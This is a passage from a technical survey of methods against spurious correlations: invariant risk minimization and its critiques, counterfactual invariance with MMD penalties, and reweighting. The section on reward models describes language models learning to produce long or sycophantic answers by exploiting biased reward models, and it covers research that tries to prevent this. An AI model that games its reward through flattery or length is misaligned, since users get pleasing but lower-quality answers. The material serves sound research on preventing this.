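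In a narrower family of environments, only the link between Y and V changes, while the label rates and P(X* | Y) stay fixed. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X*) is then fixed too, so a predictor based on X* meets IRM's definition even though X* is an effect of Y. In the earlier example with one stable sign and one shortcut, X* = 1 meant an 80% probability of Y = 1 both before and after the shortcut reversed. The restriction to causes comes from the list of allowed interventions, since IRM's objective does not refer to causes. If the label rates also change, so does P(Y | X*), and later researchers modified IRM to address this problem.

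Arjovsky and colleagues had less reason to worry about any of this, since they considered most tasks with human labels to be causal.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

IRM's objective has one minimization inside another, which makes it hard to train. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets f do all the work:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

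The factor w multiplies all of f's outputs. If changing w slightly would lower the risk in some environment, f is overconfident or underconfident there and the derivative is not zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

The squared derivative avoids the jump that occurs with a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. If φ shrinks X₂ almost to zero, the best classifier compensates by multiplying it by a very large number. The distance therefore grows without limit as φ approaches the right answer, which is to drop X₂ entirely.

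For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The proof requires about d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of features and r is the number of independent quantities that the representation keeps. With 100 features, that is about 52 environments if r = 50 and 199 if r = 1. Arjovsky and colleagues had no such proof for non-linear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

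### Colored MNIST

The best-known of those experiments uses handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, and the experimenters then flip 25% of the labels at random. They colour each image red or green to match its resulting label, but make the colour disagree with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Because of the flipped labels, the digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, while the colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments. If no labels were flipped, the digit would predict the label perfectly and a model would not need the colour.

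| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

A model that uses only colour should have log-odds of ± ln 4 in the first training environment and ± ln 9 in the second, so no single level of confidence is right in both. A model that uses only the digit should have log-odds of ± ln 3 in both. IRMv1 therefore penalises the colour model and not the digit model, but the penalty is small. If the colour model uses the average match rate of 85%, its squared derivatives add up to only 0.015, while its total risk over the two environments is 0.28 lower than the digit model's. Between these two models, IRMv1 selects the digit model only if λ is greater than about 19.

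The choice of λ and other settings therefore matters greatly, and Arjovsky and colleagues chose theirs using the test environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reran the experiment with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM at test. However, selecting the model by its score on the training environments, as one must in practice, gave a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero.

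In Colored MNIST the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour, so IRM can use a cause of the label to predict it. But Kamath and colleagues point out that one could generate the same data by drawing the label first, then drawing the digit class and the colour based on it. IRM would select the same predictor, although the digit would then be an effect of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves note that matching the distribution of the model's outputs given the label across environments could in principle solve the task equally well. This works because the digits and the label rates are the same in every environment.

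### A predictor that satisfies IRMv1 but not IRM

Kamath and colleagues also found a version of this task on which IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training. The label Y, the stable sign X* and the colour V are each +1 or −1. X* disagrees with Y in 10% of cases in every environment. V disagrees with Y in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% at test.

With squared loss and a very large λ, IRMv1 requires the average of f(X)(f(X) − Y) to be zero in each training environment. Let a be the prediction when X* and V are both +1, and b the prediction when X* is +1 and V is −1. Reversing both signs reverses the prediction. If V disagrees with the label at rate β, the requirement becomes

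a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so any a and b that satisfy the equation at two values of β satisfy it at all of them, and adding more environments of this kind rules out no further solutions. Of the four solutions, one always predicts zero, one uses only X* (a = b = 0.8), and two use V. IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which here is one of the two that use V.

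| Predictor | a | b | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM itself would reject this solution. When both signs are +1 and the predictor's output is 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in the first training environment, 0.93 in the second and 0 at test. IRM requires the average label for each output to be equal across environments, whereas IRMv1 checks one total per environment, in which errors can cancel. All the predictors except the constant one still follow X* and are right 90% of the time at test, so the problem is their confidence. The problem was also milder in neural networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

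IRM would still have problems if it were solved exactly. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant predictors, each based on a different feature. One feature is informative in the training environments but almost always zero in some others. IRM selects the predictor that uses this feature because its training loss is lower, even though the other predictor does better in the worst case. Sampling error also causes problems, because two finite datasets almost never agree exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates in one example by half a percentage point or less, the strict form of IRMv1 went from a useful predictor to one that always predicts zero.

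### More shortcuts than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label generates all the features. The label rate is the same in every environment. The stable features follow a normal distribution whose mean depends only on the label, while the means of the shortcut features also depend on the environment. P(Y | X*) is therefore constant across environments, so an invariant predictor exists even though no feature causes the label.

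If there are more training environments than shortcut features, then under mild conditions linear IRM's solution uses only the stable features. Otherwise its best solution uses shortcuts too. Suppose two shortcut features have variance 1, and their means for a positive label are 2 and 1 at one hospital and 1 and 2 at another, with the signs reversed for a negative label. Each feature's usefulness varies between the hospitals, but for a positive label their sum has a mean of 3 at both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal at both hospitals, so the sum passes IRM's test, and adding it to the stable features lowers the risk. If a third training hospital had means of 1 and 1, the sum would fail the test because its mean there would be 2. Real images may contain far more shortcut features than there are hospitals to train on.

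For non-linear models, they constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. With many shortcut features, the predictor relies on the stable features alone for almost every training case, so IRMv1's penalty is tiny. On cases from a sufficiently different environment, it uses all the features and behaves like ERM, and its accuracy can drop almost to zero if the shortcuts reverse. The proof shows that the objective cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find one. Several related methods, including one that penalizes differences in risk between environments, fail on the same constructions.

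Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to restore the guarantee for non-linear models by recovering the hidden variables behind the data and identifying which of them directly cause the label. Their predictor uses only those causes, so it would again have nothing to use in a purely anticausal task.

### Benchmarks and the view in 2026

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM over five of the datasets. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM trails by 7 points. Averaged over the other four datasets, the two methods differ by less than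 half a point.

These benchmarks may lack the kind of change that IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how images relate to labels. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, proved that when P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, IRM and ERM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. They also compared the methods on Colored MNIST and three new versions of it. IRM did much better than ERM on the original, where the label affects the colour, and on two of the new versions, one where the colour and label shared a hidden cause and one that combined both links. On the third new version, where P(Y | X) stayed the same, neither method was clearly better.

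*RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes IRMv1 as still the most widely used version of IRM, and penalizing differences in risk as more stable in practice. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He blames the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in a label, which reveals little about how a model reached its answer. He now proposes applying the idea behind IRM to language models by asking the same question in several contexts and keeping what the answers have in common.

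The November 2026 experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues are more favourable to IRM. IRMv1 beat ERM on reversed shortcuts in all nine combinations of three text datasets and three kinds of shortcut, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on ordinary data. The conditions suited IRMv1 because the planted shortcuts varied in strength between the training environments and only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model was trainable. The researchers also review earlier work on language inference, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when they were built around a known bias. The gains in the 2026 experiments extended to an anticausal task with film plots, but the researchers had kept the two film genres equally common in every environment.

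## Counterfactual invariance and the penalty that fits each causal direction, 2021

IRM learns from differences between environments and can be used without identifying which attribute is spuriously correlated with the label. In 2021, Veitch and colleagues instead assumed a single environment with V recorded for every training case. They wanted predictions that would stay the same if V alone changed, and found that the right way to train such a predictor depends on whether the label causes the features.

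"Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations" (2021) seeks to explain stress tests, in which a developer changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change how positive a classifier rates it. Realistic edits are hard to produce in bulk, so the paper looks for a substitute that needs only ordinary data.

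### A definition that no dataset can check

Let X(v) be the features that a case would have had if V had taken the value v, with everything else left alone. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if, in every case and for all values v and v′,

f(X(v)) = f(X(v′))

For a chest X-ray, X(v) and X(v′) are the images that the same patient, with the same lungs and disease, would have produced as a woman and as a man. Only one of these images exists, so nobody can check the condition directly. The condition also applies to each patient separately, so equal average predictions for women and men would not be enough to satisfy it.

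To work with this definition, Veitch and colleagues divide the features by their causal relations to Y and V.

| Part of X | When Y causes X | When X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stable part, X* | V does not affect it | V does not affect it |
| Attribute-only part | Y does not affect it | It does not affect Y |
| Shared part | Both Y and V affect it | V affects it, and it affects Y |

When predicting "helpful" votes, let V be the sentiment of the review. An enthusiastic reviewer may write more, and readers may find the extra detail helpful, so length belongs to the shared part. With this division, nobody has to list every topic, tone and turn of phrase and draw arrows between them. If V is discrete, an X* exists such that f is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X* alone, though X* may contain very little.

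The link between Y and V is "purely spurious" if Y ⊥ X | X*, V, meaning that the rest of the features add no information about the label once X* and V are known. This holds in the pneumonia graph, where the disease influences the image only through X*. It fails for Adam Sandler's name, which indicates different ratings in different genres. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether this second kind of dependence is spurious, since using genre to predict a rating may be acceptable in some applications.

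### Deriving the independences

A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only X*, so whatever independence the graph implies between X* and V must also hold between f and V.

When the label causes the features, X* is independent of V given Y, as in the pneumonia graph. A shared part adds the path X* ← Y → shared part ← V, but this path is blocked both by the collision of arrows at the shared part and by conditioning on Y. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f ⊥ V | Y, whether confounding or selection links Y and V.

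When the features cause the label, the arrow runs from X* to Y. Suppose books get more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers are more likely to mark a review as helpful. Product type is then a common cause of V and Y, which gives the path X* → Y ← product type → V. The arrows collide at Y, so the path is closed and f ⊥ V holds without conditioning. Conditioning on Y would open the path and create an association between content and sentiment. Among reviews with many helpful votes, those with little useful content are probably about books, and therefore probably positive.

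In the causal case, f ⊥ V no longer follows under selection. If a review enters the dataset only when its votes and sentiment meet some rule, restricting to the dataset opens the path X* → Y → selected ← V. Conditioning on Y closes this path but opens the path through the shared part, so f ⊥ V | Y follows only if the link is purely spurious and there is no confounding.

| Direction | Source of the link | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
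|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | Confounding, selection or both | f ⊥ V given Y |
| X causes Y | Confounding only | f ⊥ V |
| X causes Y | Selection only, purely spurious | f ⊥ V given Y |

The theorem gives no condition for a causal task with both confounding and selection. The two conditions in the table are separation and independence, the fairness criteria defined earlier.

### The marginal and conditional penalties

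Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. It takes a class of smooth functions and finds the one whose average differs most between the two. With a suitable class, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. For binary Y and V, the two penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD(P(f | V = 0), P(f | V = 1))

conditional penalty = MMD(P(f | V = 0, Y = 0), P(f | V = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f | V = 0, Y = 1), P(f | V = 1, Y = 1))

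Training minimizes the usual loss plus λ times one of these penalties, computed on each small batch of examples. The developer needs V only during training. Veitch and colleagues chose MMD for concreteness, but in principle any other way of enforcing the independence would work.

In the example from the start, the stable sign X* matches the label Y in 80% of cases and the shortcut V matches it in 90%. A classifier that follows X* ignores V, yet it outputs 1 in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases with V = 1 and in 26% of cases with V = 0. The marginal penalty, which is the wrong one here, is therefore large. The conditional penalty is zero, because the classifier outputs 1 for 80% of cases with Y = 1 and 20% of those with Y = 0, whatever V is.

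Apart from constants, the only deterministic rules that meet the marginal condition here are those based on whether the two signs agree, which they do in 74% of cases at either value of V. Such a rule is right half the time, and its output changes every time V changes. Adding random guesses can raise accuracy to at most 57%. A predictor can therefore satisfy marginal independence perfectly and still be useless and as far from counterfactual invariance as possible.

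### Guarantees on new distributions

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label rates, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. They proved that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor on every compatible distribution. The result covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

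In the anticausal case, these distributions form the narrow family described for IRM, where P(Y) and P(X* | Y) stay fixed. An invariant predictor depends only on X*, so its risk is the same across the family. The definition excludes label shift because it would change that risk.

Causal tasks need more assumptions. With selection alone, the link must be purely spurious. With confounding alone, it must be purely spurious and the contributions to the label must add up:

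Y = g(X*) + h(U) + noise

Here U is the hidden common cause. If U instead changed how X* affects Y, the relation learned in one place might not hold in another.

The best invariant predictor can do worse than a predictor that is not invariant. If Sandler's name is informative in the same way everywhere, a model that uses it does better in every environment than an invariant model, which does not use it. Veitch and colleagues proved that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the link is purely spurious and the data satisfy overlap. For a binary label, overlap means that both labels occur at every value of V.

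For a binary label in an anticausal task, this follows from considering a compatible distribution in which Y and V are unrelated. Overlap guarantees that some selection rule would produce it. V does not help prediction on that distribution, so no predictor beats the best one based on X*. Any other predictor's worst-case risk is at least as high as its risk there, and the invariant predictor's risk is the same on every compatible distribution, so no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

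### Experiments on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested these claims by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with each penalty at various strengths. Most of the data were Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

In the synthetic test, the researchers treated the review's score, Y, as a cause of the text. They drew V at random and marked it in the words "the" and "a", for example by writing "thexxxxx" for "the" when V = 1. They then sampled the reviews so that V matched the label in only 30% of cases. Because they had planted V, they could produce the exact counterfactual of each review and count how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy, while the marginal penalty reached 2.8% at best. Strong marginal penalties could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only at very low accuracy,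 much as in the numerical example.

The natural test used real sentiment as V, with the star rating as a proxy. For the anticausal task, Y was whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", which boots, for instance, usually lack. For the causal task, Y was whether a review had many helpful votes. The researchers again made V match Y 30% of the time. In the anticausal task they did this by choosing which reviews to include, and in the causal task by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. As a stress test, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa, which only roughly approximates a change in sentiment.

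In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. The effect was small, since the average change in predicted probability stayed roughly between 0.03 and 0.04 for all models.

They then varied how often V matched Y in the test data, from 20% to 80%. Ordinary models got worse as the match rate rose above the 30% seen in training, and in the causal task the ordinary model did worse than chance when the match rate was 80%. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy on the worst test set in both tasks, with a modest loss of accuracy on data like the training data. The differences were much larger in the causal task than in the anticausal one, where accuracies were mostly between about 80% and 90%.

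All of those links were artificial. Veitch and colleagues also tested a natural one in MultiNLI, where hypotheses with words such as "not" are often contradictions. They defined V as whether a hypothesis contained a negation word, divided the data into six groups by label and V, and measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, which satisfied the independence condition perfectly but reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. In these data the label itself causes the negation, but the independence given Y still holds.

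### Independence without invariance

The theorem runs in one direction only. An invariant predictor must satisfy the independence condition, but a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant.

Suppose an X-ray shows two stable signs of pneumonia, A and B. Each matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases, and given the diagnosis they are independent of each other and of sex. A predictor that follows A in women and B in men is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy in both sexes, so it satisfies f ⊥ V | Y. But A and B disagree in 32% of patients, and changing the sex of any of these patients would change the prediction, so the predictor is not counterfactually invariant. It would keep its accuracy if pneumonia became more common in men, so this failure matters more for the treatment of individual patients than for accuracy on new distributions.

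Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, independence concerns distributions, and an intervention on V can change individual outputs without changing their distribution. Second, f and V can be independent even when V affects f, for example if some values of V never occur in the training data or the graph omits a common cause of V and X. They regard the gap as unavoidable with observational data and call the independence condition "in some sense the closest proxy" available.

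Fawkes and Evans (2023) are more pessimistic in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. They rederived all the independences in the theorem by a more general argument that does not require V to be discrete, and proved that these independences alone give no information about invariance.

Their main example has a binary V and a binary output. Each case must respond to V in one of four ways: the output is always 0, always 1, equal to V or the opposite of V. If as many cases follow V as oppose it, the two groups cancel and the output is independent of V. Let p be the share of zeros at either value of V, and λ the share of cases whose output is always 0. Then

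share of cases that V does not affect = 1 − 2p + 2λ, with λ between max(0, 2p − 1) and p

When p = ½, this share can be anything from 0 to 1, so the same data fit both a model in which V never changes the output and one in which it always does. Fawkes and Evans also showed that among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the exactly invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be exactly invariant.

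That result concerns only independence, but a useful predictor is also accurate. In an anticausal task, V does not affect the label, so if the label is binary and changing V changes the prediction, one of the two predictions must be wrong. If the graph is right and f ⊥ V | Y holds, each prediction has the model's ordinary error rate, so the share of cases in which changing V changes the prediction is at most twice that rate. This limit is 40% for the predictor that switches between A and B, where the actual share is 32%, and it would be 4% for a classifier that is 98% accurate. Independence is therefore more reassuring in an accurate model than Fawkes and Evans's proof suggests, though 4% of patients can still be a lot of people.

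They also question whether X* exists in a useful form. They prove that in almost all discrete models, an invariant function can use only variables that V does not affect. If V affects every variable, only constants are invariant. Taken literally, this rules out any useful invariant predictor for an image in which sex influences every pixel.

But "almost all" again refers to models picked at random, and real mechanisms have structure. Structure can help, as in one of Fawkes and Evans's examples, where W = 2V + N and N is 0 or 1. V affects W, but whether W is odd or even depends only on N, so a predictor can recover N from W and ignore V. Text often works like this, since changing an actor's name in a review leaves the other words in place, but it is less clear that medical images do.

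A lack of correlation can also mislead, because a label can depend on words that don't individually correlate with it. Eisenstein imagines reviews in which "was" and "wasn't" are equally common whatever the sentiment, so good reviews contain "was delicious" as often as "wasn't disappointing". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

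### Penalties on reward models

Developers of language models have since applied the idea to reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned to favour long or flattering answers, the language model will produce more of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to prevent this by adding an MMD penalty to the reward model's loss. They divide the unwanted property V, such as length, into bins, and the penalty sums the distances between the reward distributions of all pairs of bins.

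This is the marginal penalty, f ⊥ V. It fits the usual causal direction because people read the answers before choosing, so the text causes the label. The graph also has an arrow from V to the label, for annotators who simply like long answers. That arrow doesn't affect the fit, because it meets the others at the label, which is a collider. The penalty fits only if nothing else links V to quality. If a stronger model wrote the longer and more accurate answers, length and quality would share a cause, and the penalty would remove some of the evidence of quality.

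Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. In their sycophancy experiment, they placed "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20%. The planted link is anticausal because the label determined the text. In their discrimination experiment, they used real human preferences between answers in conversations that mention traits such as age, race or gender, and measured how much these traits influenced the final model's decisions.

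| Penalty on the reward model | Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase (%) | Average discrimination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.67 | 0.121 |
| Marginal | 62.64 | 0.058 |
| Conditional | 19.78 | 0.084 |

The conditional penalty did best where the label produced the text, and the marginal one did best where people had judged finished text. The theorem predicts this pattern, although Wang and colleagues do not explain their results this way, and these are only two experiments. In a third, on reviews where a topic such as food predicted positive sentiment, the conditional penalty usually reduced the bias more. But on film reviews that mentioned the topic, accuracy averaged 58% with the conditional penalty, 74% with no penalty and 88% with the marginal one. The theorem makes no clear prediction for this case, because every review came with both a chosen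 and a rejected answer, so conditioning on whether an answer was chosen or rejected is not the same as conditioning on sentiment.

Researchers with competing methods have found smaller benefits. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) trained small reward models on BERT's output and varied the strength of the planted link at test time. The penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.47 to 0.54 for sycophancy. For topic bias, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.34, still below the 0.49 that random scoring gets. The paper's own method, which tries to recover the hidden variables that V does not influence, reached 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.60 for topic bias.

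Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, had better results with the penalty on a larger model. A planted phrase cut an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, while a model trained with the penalty scored 67.1%. Their own method scored 70.6% on the same altered data without any information about the shortcut. On mathematics problems, its rewards also varied less with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in average reward across length groups, compared with 0.09 for the penalty.

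Language models can now write the counterfactual examples that were hard to obtain in 2021, which allows a more direct approach. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model on pairs of answers that a language model has edited to differ mainly in one aspect of quality. These edits can also change the style, so the training data include pairs of answers matched with a question they don't address, labelled as ties. Training on these ties should stop the reward model from scoring an irrelevant answer higher because it has bullet points.

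*DynaCF* (2026) comes closest to testing the original definition case by case. It rewrites the chosen answer to change its formatting, length or tone while keeping its meaning, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the preference reverses. This tests invariance directly rather than independence, provided that the rewrite preserves the meaning. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity score to zero, so an untested answer gets the same score as one that passed.

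## Reweighting and independence penalties for a known shortcut, 2021 to 2025

The conditional penalty of 2021 compares groups within each label without changing the training data. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) instead reweights the data so that V no longer predicts Y, then penalizes any remaining dependence on V. Like the 2021 penalty, this method requires V only during training.

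### Weighting toward an ideal distribution

The method assumes the pneumonia graph and the narrow family of distributions described for IRM, in which only the link between Y and V changes. Each distribution in the family has the form

P(X | X*, V) P(X* | Y) P(Y) Pₜ(V | Y)

where only the last factor varies. Risk invariance here means having the same risk on all of them.

The family includes an ideal distribution in which the label and the attribute are independent, so Pₜ(V | Y) = P(V). As in the earlier argument about worst-case risk, V does not help prediction there, so the best predictor uses X* alone. This predictor is also the best risk-invariant predictor.

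Training data rarely come from the ideal distribution, but weights can imitate it. Each case gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

which is how common its combination of label and attribute would be under independence, divided by how common it actually is. The label-shift weights described earlier depended on the label alone. In the running example, Y is balanced and the shortcut V matches it in 90% of training cases.

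| Label and attribute | Share of training cases | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, V = 1 | 45% | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 25% |
| Y = 0, V = 0 | 45% | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 25% |
| Y = 1, V = 0 | 5% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 25% |
| Y = 0, V = 1 | 5% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 25% |

After weighting, V = 1 is equally common with either label, so its contribution to the log-odds falls from ln 9 to ln 1 = 0. The best classifier then uses only the stable sign X*, which contributes ± ln 4, so it stays 80% accurate when the shortcut reverses.

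### Large weights and missing pairs

Weighting would be enough with unlimited data, but in a training set of 1,000 cases, the 100 in which V and Y disagree carry half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which 100 were sampled. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 360, meaning the weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases. If V matched the label in 99% of cases, the rare pairs would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. The error bound that Makar and colleagues derive also grows with the largest weight.

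The weights also require overlap, meaning that every pair of label and attribute must occur in the training data. If a dataset contains no healthy women, P(y, v) is zero for that pair and the formula divides by zero. When V matches the label in every training case, a classifier that follows V makes no training errors, and nothing in the data distinguishes the shortcut from a real sign of disease. The conditional penalty also fails in this case, because it has no second group to compare within each label. Including a few healthy women would technically satisfy overlap, but every estimate would then depend on those few images.

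### Combining the weights with a penalty

A penalty can reduce this variance by ruling out models that depend on V. The marginal penalty is the obvious choice, but it needs weights because it otherwise penalizes the correct model. In the running example, a classifier that follows X* has output rates of 74% and 26% at the two values of V without weights. After weighting, both rates are 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, so the penalty is zero.

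Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that if Y and V are correlated, a strict enough unweighted penalty excludes the best invariant predictor. A developer who uses one has to trade accuracy for robustness. They therefore put the weights into both parts of the training objective:

minimize Σᵢ uᵢ × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × MMD²(φ at V = 0, φ at V = 1)

Here φ is the network's internal representation, from which its last layer computes the prediction, and the MMD is computed on the weighted cases.

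Under the ideal distribution, X* is independent of V, so a representation that uses only X* has an MMD of zero. The penalty therefore excludes many models but never the best invariant predictor, no matter how strict the penalty is. A smaller set of candidates is less likely to include one that fits the training data by luck.

For linear models, this gain has a formula. Let Δ be the difference between the average features at V = 0 and at V = 1 on the ideal distribution, such as the average man's X-ray minus the average woman's. If the MMD is at most τ, the model's weight vector has a component of at most τ/‖Δ‖ in the direction of Δ. Let n be the number of cases and A the greatest permitted length of the weight vector. Let B₁ be the largest size of the features along Δ, and B₂ their largest size in all other directions. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit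 random labels, is then at most

without the penalty: A √(B₁² + B₂²) / √n

with the penalty: (A B₂ + τ B₁/‖Δ‖) / √n

If A = 1, B₁ = 12 and B₂ = 5, a perfectly enforced penalty lowers the numerator from 13 to 5. The benefit is largest when the attribute dominates the input, as when a background fills most of a photograph. Both expressions are upper limits, so a lower one suggests less overfitting but does not prove it. This analysis covers data from the ideal distribution. With weighted data, the penalty still shrinks the set of models, but large weights add to the error.

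### Results on birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested the method on their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land. The background matched the bird in 90% of training images, and the test sets covered many match rates. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Averaged over 20 runs, combining weights with the penalty did best, especially on test sets far from the training distribution. Weighting did best among the methods without an MMD penalty. A strict penalty without weights gave fairly steady but poor performance across test sets, as the theory predicts. The penalty also helped when the model was trained on the ideal distribution, where there was no shortcut to remove and the weights were all about equal. That advantage disappeared when the images used the original background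 photographs instead of ones generated from 500 hand-picked clear examples.

On chest X-rays with sex as the shortcut, the AUROC after a shift was 0.75 for reweighting combined with an independence penalty, 0.69 for reweighting alone and 0.62 for ordinary training.

The penalty can overfit, because a network may learn a φ that looks independent of V only on the training cases. To choose settings, Makar and colleagues therefore discarded every model whose weighted MMD on five held-out portions of the data was significantly above zero, then picked the most accurate of the rest. In their ablation this worked better than choosing by accuracy alone. With only five measurements, though, a model with a large MMD can pass the test if the measurements are noisy.

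### Penalizing within each label instead

The conditional penalty needs no weights, but it is hard to estimate because each small training batch has to contain enough cases with each label. Makar and colleagues give the example of a batch of 16 cases when 10% of patients are sick. The penalty for the sick class is then estimated from about two patients, who also have to be divided by sex.

In the running example, each rare pair makes up 5% of the data, so a batch of 16 has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of lacking a given rare pair. Only about three batches in ten contain both rare pairs and so allow a comparison within both labels.

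The weighted penalty pools the labels, which gives it more cases for each value of V, but it also needs the rare pairs. About 19% of batches of 16 (0.9¹⁶) contain no rare case, so V equals Y for every case in them. No choice of weights can then separate V from Y, and the penalty discourages the model from telling the labels apart. Larger batches help both methods. With 128 cases, a given rare pair is missing only about 0.1% of the time. In the Waterbirds tests, the conditional penalty did much worse than the weighted one at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every batch size.

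In return, the conditional penalty enforces a stronger condition. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick men and 10% of healthy men, but 60% of sick women and 40% of healthy women. If half of the patients are sick, the model flags 50% of each sex on the ideal distribution, so a weighted marginal penalty on its outputs is zero. Yet the model is 90% accurate for men and 60% accurate for women, so its risk changes with the share of women. The conditional penalty would be positive, because the model flags sick men and sick women at different rates.

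Makar and colleagues prove that a model's risk anywhere in the family exceeds its risk on the ideal distribution by less than 2τ. But their proof assumes that the label can be computed exactly from φ, which this model's outputs do not allow. In practice, if the stable signs are as clear in women as in men, the weighted loss also discourages such a model, because using the signs better in women would lower the loss.

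### Several attributes, some of them irrelevant

Hospitals record many attributes, and a developer may not know which ones a model could exploit. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use the example of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that doctors look for in photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the photograph directly. A patient's sugar intake affects the disease but probably has no separate effect on the photograph, so a model cannot use it as a shortcut. Only attributes that affect the image directly, such as camera quality, need correction.

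Zheng and Makar look for those attributes with two tests. The first drops an attribute if it is independent of the label given all the other attributes. The second keeps an attribute only if the image still carries information about it given the label and the other attributes. Independence tests are weak on raw images because they have so many dimensions, so Zheng and Makar train a network to predict the attributes from the image on one part of the data, then run the tests on its predictions for the other part.

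Selecting attributes also makes overlap easier to satisfy. Two binary attributes and a binary label have eight combinations, whereas twelve binary attributes and a binary label have 2¹³ = 8,192, and few datasets contain them all.

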